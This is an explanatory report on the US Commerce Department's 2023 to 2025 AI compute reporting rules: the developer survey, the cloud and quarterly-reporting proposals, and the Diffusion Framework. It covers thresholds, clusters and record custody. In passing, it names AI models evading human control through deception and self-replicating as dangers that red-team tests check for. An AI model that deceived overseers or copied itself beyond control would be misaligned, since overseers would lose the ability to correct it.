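# Who Held the Records: What US Compute Reporting Rules of 2023 to 2025 Required Firms to Keep and to Send to Government

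## The four sets of duties, their legal force, and how to tell who holds a record

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States government drew up four sets of duties for private firms to record, or report to the government, how they used large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence. The duties fell on AI developers, cloud providers that rent out computers, and data center operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, wrote and ran all four. One was a survey that companies had to answer, two were drafts with no legal force, and one was a regulation that took effect a week before a change of president.

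Most of this work began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The government's daily journal, the Federal Register (2023), printed it two days later. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, so BIS needed powers granted by Congress to reach private companies. It used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, for the survey and one of the drafts, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for the other draft. The regulation came from export control law and did not depend on Biden's order.

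### Why governments want records of computing power

Training an AI model is much easier to observe from outside than the model itself, which is software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the process. A developer first designs the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it as code. At that point the outputs are largely meaningless. The developer then feeds in large quantities of data while an algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. For the most advanced models, this takes large clusters of advanced chips. By 2025, leading developers had increased the computing power used for their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and it was still growing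 severalfold each year.

Somebody has to buy chips on that scale, ship them, house them, power them and schedule work on them, and each step produces paperwork or a log. A government that can read these records learns who could train a frontier model, often before the model exists.

Biden's main concern was what models could do. His order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. Nobody can confirm that a model fits this description until it has been built and tested, but a developer can estimate in advance how many operations its training will take. The order therefore used a threshold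 as a proxy, 10²⁶ training operations for most models, until Commerce defined its own technical conditions. If developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Biden told Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

BIS gave different reasons for different rules, and the reasons explain why the records differ.

- In the quarterly reporting proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), BIS wanted an inventory. It needed to know how many US companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, and how safe and secure the models were, because the defense industry would come to rely on them.
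- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed cloud rule, started from foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move quickly to replacements. Here the missing fact was a customer's identity.
- With the Diffusion Framework BIS wanted the largest clusters to stand in places where the risk of theft or misuse was comparatively low. That calls for records of where chips are and who uses them.

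### Operations, training runs, clusters and clouds

A computational operation is a single step of arithmetic. Biden's order covers both integer operations, on whole numbers, and floating-point operations, on numbers stored as an integer scaled by an exponent (roughly, scientific notation). Most of the arithmetic in training repeats one routine, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). In its September 2024 proposal, BIS followed industry convention and counted that routine as two operations. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a million repetitions of the routine, or two million operations. A firm that counted each repetition as one operation would report half the computing power of a firm that followed the convention.

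In both of its proposals, BIS defined a training run as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. The September 2024 version expressly covers both the main run and fine-tuning, the further training a developer gives a model afterward. Biden had used the phrase more narrowly in his order, for a foreign customer's training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

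A cluster is a set of machines joined by a network fast enough for them to share one job. The legal texts speak of machines "transitively connected", which means that if machine A links to B and B links to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a cable between them. The measure of a cluster is its theoretical maximum speed in operations per second. The measure of a training run is a total. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

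total operations = maximum speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

A cluster at the order's interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10⁶ seconds, about eleven and a half days, to carry out 10²⁶ operations at full theoretical speed. Real jobs run below that speed. At an assumed 40 percent of it, the run would take about 29 days. A list of clusters gives only each cluster's maximum speed, so determining what a firm actually trained requires logs of its runs.

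In these rules, a cloud provider is a firm that sells Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), meaning it rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed cloud rule covered free trials as well as paid services, and whole machines as well as parts of one. It also counted American resellers as providers, but excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account with a US provider to resell the service.

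When a developer rents computing power, the evidence of how it was used is divided between the developer and the provider. The developer typically controls the operating system and the applications, while the provider runs most of the hardware. The provider can therefore see which machines were busy, for how long and who paid, but it may not know what the developer was doing with them. The developer knows that it was training a model and how large the model was. A developer that owns its cluster has all of this information.

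### The four instruments

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from developers and to propose the cloud rule. The deadline fell on Sunday 28 January 2024. One of the first two instruments came out before it and the other after.

| Date | What BIS issued | Whom it addressed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2024 | Survey of AI developers | Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models | Mandatory for those companies |
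| 29 January 2024 | Proposed rule on cloud customers | US cloud providers and, through them, their foreign resellers | None unless BIS issued a final rule; comments due by 29 April 2024 |
| 11 September 2024 | Proposed rule on quarterly reports | US persons, including companies, that train very large models or acquire very large clusters | None unless BIS issued a final rule; comments due by 11 October 2024 |
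| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, an interim final rule | Exporters of advanced chips, and data center operators seeking approved status | In effect from 13 January 2025; compliance due from 15 May 2025, and for some paragraphs from 15 January 2026 |

A mandatory survey legally requires only the companies that receive it to respond, and only to the questions it contains. BIS acknowledged these limits in September 2024, when it proposed to turn a single collection into a standing duty for every company over the thresholds.

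A proposed rule is a draft regulation. The agency publishes it, collects comments, and may then revise it, drop it or issue a final version, and only a final version binds anyone. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, made this distinction in a decision of May 2026. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) treats a request for comment on a proposed rule as the hallmark of an interim step, in contrast to a definitive announcement of policy. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, still listed the quarterly reporting rule as unfinished, based on a copy from 15 November 2024. The deadlines and retention periods in the two proposals therefore describe what firms would have had to do if the rules had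 been made final. The drafts are still good evidence of what BIS thought it needed and what it thought firms could bear.

An interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency collects comments, rather than after. The Diffusion Framework took legal effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in print, but BIS gave firms until 15 May to comply so that they could study the rule and comment on it. Shortly before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it rescinded most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients.

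The Diffusion Framework's record-keeping duties for data centers applied only to companies with validated end user (VEU) status, which pre-approves a company to receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS had opened that status to data centers in October 2024, on security conditions. A company could avoid these duties by not applying for the status, but companies that received the survey had to answer it.

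### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is a single line, section 2(ggg), in the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda.

That line ended the president's instruction to Commerce but did not itself withdraw what BIS had already published under that instruction. Trump addressed this three days later in an order published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy, or to propose doing so. Where that would take time, the agencies were to grant whatever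 exemptions the existing rules allowed.

The revocation of Biden's order affected the four instruments differently. The survey and the quarterly proposal lost their mandate, which had rested on that order. The cloud proposal lost the mandate only for its AI provisions, chiefly the reports on foreign customers who train large models. It also rested on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, and which directed Commerce to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers. That order is not among the 78 revoked. The Diffusion Framework, which had a separate basis in export control law, stayed on the books.

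### Five questions to ask of any record

Biden's order required developers to provide "information, reports, or records", a phrase that covers material held in very different places. A log that stays on a company's server and a summary that the company emails to the government may describe the same training run, but different people can read, lose or leak them. It therefore matters who has custody of a record, meaning who physically holds it and is responsible for protecting it. Five questions establish who that is.

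1. Who creates the record? It may be the developer, the cloud provider, a reseller or the government itself.
2. Who keeps it, and for how long? A retained record is one that the firm must keep for a set time and need not send to government unless asked.
3. What goes to government without a request? A scheduled report goes at fixed dates. An event report goes when something specified happens, such as a foreign customer training a large model.
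4. What must the firm hand over if the government asks? This is production on request, and it can reach retained records that no report ever mentions.
5. Does a third party see the record? An outside auditor might, or a second agency, or the provider whose services a reseller sells.

The second and third questions are the easiest to confuse. A duty to report does not by itself require a firm to keep the evidence behind the report, and a firm may have to keep evidence that it never reports.

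Bank records are a familiar example. Suppose a woman opens an account at an American bank. The bank creates a record by taking her name, address and date of birth, checking them against her passport and filing the result. It must keep the identifying details for years after she closes the account. It doesn't send the file to anyone, but it produces the file if a bank examiner asks. The examiner is then the only outsider who has read it.

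Some months later she begins to make cash deposits, each just below the amount at which the bank would have to report the cash to the Treasury. The bank sends a suspicious-activity report to the Treasury bureau that collects them. This is an event report, because the deposits triggered it rather than a calendar date. The bank must keep a copy of the report and its supporting papers, and may not tell the customer about it. Police and other agencies with access to the Treasury's database can read the report without contacting the bank, but they must ask the bank for the supporting papers. There are now two kinds of record about this customer, the first held only by the bank and the second also held by the government.

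The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a looser version of this comparison when it announced the cloud proposal. Its *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) notes that other industries already have "know your customer" rules, meant to help firms spot risks such as fraud and terrorist financing. The proposal had the same two parts as the bank's duties. The provider would keep a customer file, and it would send Commerce a report when a foreign customer set out to train a large model.

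## Answering the January 2024 survey of AI developers

BIS sent its survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024 to carry out section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In that section, Biden directed Commerce to require information on training, model weights and safety tests from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to. He also directed it to require information on large computing clusters from anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed one.

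A company had to describe its current and planned training activities, so the requirement covered models that did not yet exist. It also had to describe the physical and digital protections around the training process.

A developer answering the survey had to state who owned its models' weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor differ when, for example, a developer stores its weights on a cloud provider's machines. Protection matters because a thief who copies the weights has the trained model without paying for the training.

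The third subject was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its flaws. Companies had to provide the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. But NIST had 270 days to write that guidance and Commerce had only 90 to start collecting, so Biden added an interim list. Until the guidance existed, a company had to include the results of any tests it had conducted on four dangers:

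- helping non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication, meaning a model that copies or spreads itself.

Under the interim list, a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no result to hand over.

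The owner had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The interim definition covered only machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. If a company had trained one model across two cities, with 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in each, it would have had no cluster to report, because neither city's machines reached the threshold of 10²⁰ even though the combined total was 1.2 × 10²⁰.

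Biden set the interim threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. It applied to "any model that was trained" with more than that amount. This wording is hard to reconcile with the duty to report plans, since a planned model has not yet used any operations.

Section 4.2(a) required companies to "provide" and "report" information, but not to keep records. A developer could have reported a training run and then deleted the logs without violating it. Only a few paragraphs later did Biden address retention, when he told Commerce to specify the records that foreign resellers of cloud services must "securely maintain".

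### Who received the survey and what they answered

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the survey in advance at a Hoover Institution event. She expected companies to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power and about their safety testing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days after BIS issued the survey, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports and that companies now had to share the information.

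Neither statement named a recipient. The trade press article *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* reported that officials had been warning companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon that a requirement was coming. That makes these four likely recipients, but it does not prove that BIS sent them the questionnaire.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the survey's date and described its recipients in September 2024, in the preamble to the quarterly reporting proposal. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, a legal analysis, inferred from the proposal that this was the survey the White House had referred to in January. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

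Biden's order also covered firms that owned a large cluster and rented it all out. BIS may not have surveyed any of them, since the preamble describes the survey's recipients only as actual or prospective model developers.

The fullest official account of the answers is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. It does not mention the protection of model weights or give the number of companies.

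In September 2024, BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This is the nearest thing to a count of the companies surveyed, but it covers those that would have to file quarterly reports, and the number that received or answered the survey could be quite different. BIS added that all or virtually all models then in use were below the threshold for models. If so, most of what companies reported about models earlier that year must have concerned plans, or models below the threshold.

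None of these official statements includes the questionnaire, the recipients' names or the number of responses. The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 legal memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, noted that the government had published no details of the requirements beyond its announcements.

### What a recipient had to do

The questions are not public, but the Bureau of Industry and Security posts the general rules for answering them, part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. This regulation governs the bureau's surveys of defense-related industries, which it has conducted for decades.

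A survey arrives with a letter that states its purpose and deadline. The recipient must send a complete and adequate response by the deadline, and a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the company's knowledge. If BIS asked for specifics, it treats a total as inadequate. For example, a developer with three clusters would have failed to comply if BIS had asked about each one and the developer reported only their combined computing power. A confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a failure to comply, because the statutory duty overrides private contracts.

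BIS may grant extensions, generally of no more than two weeks, but requesting one does not suspend the deadline. It may also, at its discretion, exempt some recipients, including companies with no physical presence in the United States and companies less than a year old. The exemption for young companies might have mattered in AI, where a well-funded laboratory can plan a very large training run within months of its founding.

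If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for the information. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model, so the prospect of prison or a contempt order gave recipients a better reason to answer.

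Part 702 sets no retention period. A recipient had to assemble, certify and send the information, and BIS then held the answers under confidentiality rules. The company kept the logs, test reports and purchase records behind the answers for as long as it chose, unless another law or the survey itself required more.

### How much of its power the government used

The legal authority for the survey is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555 as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It allows much more than a questionnaire. The president may obtain information, require reports, require "the keeping of such records", inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this authority to Commerce, which has delegated it to BIS.

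Under the conditions Congress set, the information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, a competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must not already have adequate data from another source. A company that provides a sworn true copy of its documents, or agrees with the government on what they contain, cannot be compelled to produce the originals anywhere other than where it usually keeps them.

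BIS used its power to obtain information and require reports. In part 702, it restated the power to require record-keeping but imposed no general duty to retain records. Its accounts of the AI survey mention no data center inspections or sworn testimony. BIS officials had legal authority to seek an inspection to check a reported cluster against the machines in the building, but as far as is known, the survey relied on what companies chose to certify.

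### Whether a law on industrial preparedness can support AI reporting

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could direct industry toward military needs. Surveys support that purpose, and in 2003 Congress added a sentence to section 705 that expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. According to GAO, agencies can survey the industrial base for vulnerabilities. In a typical example, the Bureau of Industry and Security planned a survey after a congressionally mandated report of December 2023 to find out how much critical US supply chains depended on older types of chips made by Chinese companies.

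BIS argued in September 2024 that AI developers belong in the same category as other defense suppliers. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve maneuverability and accuracy, and makers of radar and satellites use them to filter out noise. Dual-use foundation models could improve such products further, and rival militaries are working to adopt these models. BIS wanted an inventory of developers in case the government had to stimulate production.

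The argument for asking about safety also treats AI models as a defense supply, and safety data as evidence of their quality. An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents if someone builds it into military equipment, and a model that an enemy can disable or manipulate is of little use, so BIS wanted test results and details of cybersecurity. It also wanted red-team results on weapons, because adversaries might use the models too and the defense industry would have to prepare countermeasures.

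Ashley Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against this use of the Defense Production Act in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra argues that Section 705 allows the government to collect information only to enforce or administer the Act, which is meant to ensure supplies for "national defense", a term Congress defined. Presidents have used the Act to address shortages of physical goods, from military minerals in the Cold War to ventilators in the pandemic. In Mehra's view, AI was not in short supply, and the information seemed more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything. Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in broad statutory language.

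Some of the administration's own statements support this argument. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) quotes the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they’re released to the public", which is the aim of a product safety regulator. BIS published its detailed defense rationale more than seven months after it issued the survey.

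Even so, Mehra overstates the mismatch by attributing to the reporting duty aims that come from the order's opening sections, such as labeling AI content and reducing discrimination. Section 4.2(a) itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the dangers it names include biological weapons and software exploits. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The disagreement is therefore more about how closely the government tied its questions to defense than about whether it may question AI companies at all.

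The phrase "on an ongoing basis" raises a harder legal issue. The Institute for Law & AI called two popular objections legally dubious: that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. But it found the continuing duty to report unusual, because past surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time. BIS had last assessed the AI sector in 1994. The memo also cites President George H. W. Bush's objection, when he renewed the Act in 1992, that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in them. His objection does not bind a court, but it shows that unease about section 705 long predates the 2024 survey.

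BIS has a reasonable argument from the text of section 705. Congress authorized "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and a power to make companies keep records would be odd if the government could question them only once. A single survey of AI developers therefore looks well within section 705, while permanent reporting is defensible on the wording but has little precedent. No one had sued when the institute wrote its memo, and Trump's revocation of the order six months later removed the main reason to sue.

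Later critics have objected to government demands more intrusive than the survey. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that the Act's information powers were meant to be marginal and administrative, and do not comfortably support forcing a company to disclose a model to the government. The survey asked for information about models, which is closer to the industrial assessments that the paper accepts Commerce may carry out. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) draws a similar distinction. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, probably under the part of the Act that lets a president direct production and contracts. Rozenshtein considers that far more coercive than Biden's reporting duty, which Republicans had called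 overreach. He adds that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI at all.

### What remained of the duty after January 2025

A survey is finished once the recipient has answered it adequately. Before Trump revoked Biden's order, Commerce had announced that companies had reported to it. The revocation ended the order's instruction to keep collecting information, which BIS had planned to do through quarterly reports.

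It did not repeal section 705 or part 702, which are the basis for the duty to answer a survey. It also did not clearly excuse anyone who had ignored the 2024 questionnaire. Under the neighboring section of the U.S. Code, the end of a rule or order issued under the Act does not prevent prosecution for an earlier offense.

BIS could in principle send AI developers a new survey. Congress had extended the Act through September 2026, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) shows the administration still using it in October. Even if the rest of the Act expires, Section 705 stays in force for two more years.

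The Trump administration has preferred to ask AI developers for cooperation rather than require it. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that Biden's order had foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime. Defense One (2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers of the most advanced systems to give the government access 30 days before public release and forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this oversight as voluntary. Participating companies let officials examine the model itself, which Biden's survey never required, but companies face no subpoena under Trump's order if they decline.

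## Reporting training runs and clusters every quarter under the 2024 proposal

The January 2024 survey went only to companies that BIS had picked. In September 2024, BIS proposed adding section 702.7 to the same regulations. It would have required any firm above either of two thresholds to identify itself to BIS and report every quarter. BIS never made the section final, so the process described here is how a firm would have complied.

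### Who would have had to report

The proposed rule in the Federal Register applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and lawful permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centers.

A branch is part of the company that opens it, while a subsidiary is a separate legal person. Because BIS mentioned only branches, the law firm Steptoe inferred that subsidiaries of US companies fell outside the rule. That seems right for a subsidiary incorporated abroad, but one incorporated in Delaware is an organization formed under US law. An American developer might therefore have kept a training run out of the reports by having an Irish subsidiary conduct it, unless BIS could show that the parent was really in charge.

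A Paris laboratory that rented American machines would not have had to report its training, but the machines' American owner would have had to report the cluster if it was large enough.

### The first trigger: a run above 10²⁶ operations

A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it conducted "any AI model training run" of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to do so within six months. That wording does not limit the duty to dual-use foundation models. A company that trained a weather model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have had to send a notice and then answer questions mostly about dual-use foundation models, even if it had none. In the preamble, BIS described the trigger as applying to training runs for dual-use foundation models, so it may not have intended this result.

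BIS counted fine-tuning as training but did not say whether to add it to the main run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it. The developer would have to report if these count as one run, because the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses the threshold, but not if they count as two. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, found the definition unclear and asked BIS to list activities that firms need not report (CCIA, 2024).

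The counting method can also decide whether a run close to the threshold exceeds it. A developer can calculate the number of operations from the model's design, or estimate it from how long the chips ran and how busy they were. The second method also counts work the chips repeated after a failure. If repeated work adds 10 percent to a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the run is below the threshold by the first method and above it by the second. The Software & Information Industry Association, another trade group, wanted a common method and recommended principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already agreed on (SIIA 2024). BIS had settled one part of the question by noting that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

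BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, to a separate survey. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, gives an example of how that category could exclude a model trained on more biological data than one it includes. One model's training data is 60 percent biological. Another's is 40 percent biological, but the developer uses twice as much data in total. The second model is trained on a third more biological data than the first, yet only the first is trained "primarily" on such data.

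### The second trigger: a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second

A firm would also have had to report if it acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between machines.

BIS changed the order's interim definition in two ways. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), a law firm's analysis, points out that BIS narrowed the definition by raising the networking speed from 100 gigabits per second. BIS also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, which widened the definition. The company with 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in each of two cities, which had no cluster to report under the order, could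 have had one under the proposal if the link between the cities was fast enough and BIS accepted it as "data center networking".

Dividing the speed threshold by one chip's peak speed gives the number of chips, but peak speed depends on numerical precision, which BIS did not specify. AI chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2024, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both are "dense" speeds, in line with BIS's wording "without sparsity", which excludes a feature that doubles the advertised peak by skipping zeros.

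10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips at 16-bit precision

10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips at 8-bit precision

BIS did not specify which numerical precision companies should use to measure a cluster against the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A company with a cluster of 70,000 H100s would have had about 6.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16-bit precision, below the threshold, and 1.4 × 10²⁰ at 8-bit, above it. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format, but "for AI training" could mean whichever format the owner uses to train. A cautious lawyer would probably have told the company to report.

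The training-run trigger avoids this problem because it counts each operation once at any precision. It also covers firms that the cluster trigger misses. At 40 percent utilization, 101,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision pass 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A firm with 20,000 of them would need about 146 days, and its run would be reportable even though its cluster would not be on either count.

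### One notice, from 15 April onward

Suppose BIS had finalized the rule in time for 2025. A developer is about to finish a cluster of 120,000 H100s and plans to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 May. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the run will take about 49 days.

Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The April notice had to identify everything planned until 15 October. BIS prescribed no format, and Steptoe thought the notice could be fairly general, so a few sentences might have been enough. Developers would give the detail later, when answering questions BIS would send after receiving the notice. BIS set deadlines for the developer but none for itself, so the dates of its steps below are assumptions.

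| Date in 2025 | What happens | Deadline in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | The developer emails notice of the cluster and the planned run | Fixed quarterly date |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions | None |
| 1 May | Training starts | None |
| 22 May | The developer answers | 30 calendar days after receiving the questions |
| 29 May | BIS replies that the answers are incomplete | None |
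| 12 June | The developer resubmits | 14 calendar days after BIS's reply |
| About 19 June | Training ends | None |
| 20 June | BIS asks for clarification | None |
| 27 June | The developer clarifies | 7 calendar days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| 15 July | The developer sends its next notice | Fixed quarterly date |

BIS learns of the run two weeks before it starts, but only from a short email. The developer's first answers arrive three weeks into the run, and its complete answers arrive six weeks in. The last clarification comes a week after the run ends. The proposal did not require the developer to wait for BIS at any point, and Steptoe noted that it would not have given BIS power to order specific safety or security measures.

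If the resubmission was still incomplete, BIS could have kept returning it, allowing another 14 days each time. Mayer Brown pointed out that a developer that ignored the questions would have faced the same subpoena and criminal penalties as a company that ignored a survey.

Suppose the developer reports the finished run and cluster on 15 July and then has no further plans. On each of the next seven quarterly dates, from 15 October 2025 to 15 April 2027, it must email an affirmation that it has no applicable activities. It can then stop until it has something to report again.

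The developer still owns its cluster of 120,000 chips and uses it every day. However, the activities that count under the text of section 702.7 are acquiring, developing and coming into possession of a cluster, which are all events that end. Biden's order also covered possessing one. On a literal reading of the section, the developer could truthfully affirm that it had no applicable activities while its cluster was running at full speed. A firm that had bought its cluster years before the rule might never have had to report it.

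In the preamble, however, BIS said that a company had to keep filing for as long as it met the reporting requirements, but could send a simple notice if nothing had changed. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, asked whether a company must report the same cluster again every quarter, and the trade group SIIA asked the same about models and clusters in continuous use. CCIA, another trade group, suggested letting a firm affirm that a reported cluster was still operating. This was close to the simple notice promised in the preamble, so BIS could have resolved the confusion by including that notice in the rule.

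### What BIS would have received and what the firm had to keep

BIS had to ask about four topics and could ask about others. Three came from Biden's order and had already appeared in the survey: training activities, model weights and red-team tests. BIS added the fourth, which covered other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. In the preamble, however, BIS attributed all four to the order.

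The topics do not include a cluster's location or total computing power. Biden had expressly told Commerce to collect both, and BIS repeated that instruction in the preamble, so the omission looks like an oversight. It would have mattered most for a cloud provider that owned a very large cluster but trained no models. The provider would have notified BIS of the cluster and then received required questions about models it did not have. BIS would have had to add a question to find out which state the machines were in.

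As a remedy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. It wanted owners to report how many chips of each type they had, how much power the cluster drew, and how much of its time went to training rather than to running finished models. Reporting the time spent on training would have required cloud providers to know what their customers were doing, which they often do not.

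Under the draft, BIS would have held a growing file of detailed answers, but the draft set no retention period for the evidence behind them. The existing part 702 did not set one either. When BIS created that part, it explained the purpose of each section in the Federal Register (2015), and that explanation includes no duty to retain records.

The deadlines gave firms a practical reason to keep their records for a while. If the developer in the example had deleted its training logs on 22 May, it might have been unable to correct its answers in June. Once BIS had no more questions, however, the developer could have deleted the logs without breaking any rule in part 702. If BIS had later doubted the reported total of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it might have had nothing to check the developer's statement against. BIS could have asked for copies of logs in its questions, in which case the government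 would have held those copies along with the answers.

MIRI suggested asking cluster operators how long they kept their activity logs, which would have shown BIS what firms did without setting a minimum retention period. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, proposed checking developers' reports against records held by others. BIS would keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips, chipmakers would report large sales, and developers would state which hardware they had used for each reportable run. This addresses a weakness in the draft, which relied on firms to identify themselves. Because section 702.7 gave no one else a duty to tell BIS, a company that crossed a threshold and kept quiet might have gone unnoticed.

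### How often to report

BIS asked for comments on the schedule, the thresholds and how to store the data. The trade groups wanted a schedule with fewer reports, while the safety groups wanted faster reporting.

CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted firms to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted only annual reports. All three based much of their case on the workload for firms.

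BIS had estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Split among 15 companies, the most that BIS thought exceeded the thresholds, that is 333 hours each per year, or about 83 hours per quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. All three trade groups considered the estimate too low. The US Chamber of Commerce said a company would need to coordinate its lawyers and the staff who run its hardware, build its models, conduct red-team tests and forecast customers' demand.

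The lowest average that BIS's numbers allow is 333 hours per company, a figure the Chamber described as the maximum that BIS expected of any company. If only five companies had to report, the same 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 hours each. BIS was therefore less optimistic than its critics believed, although it published no breakdown that would let anyone test its estimate.

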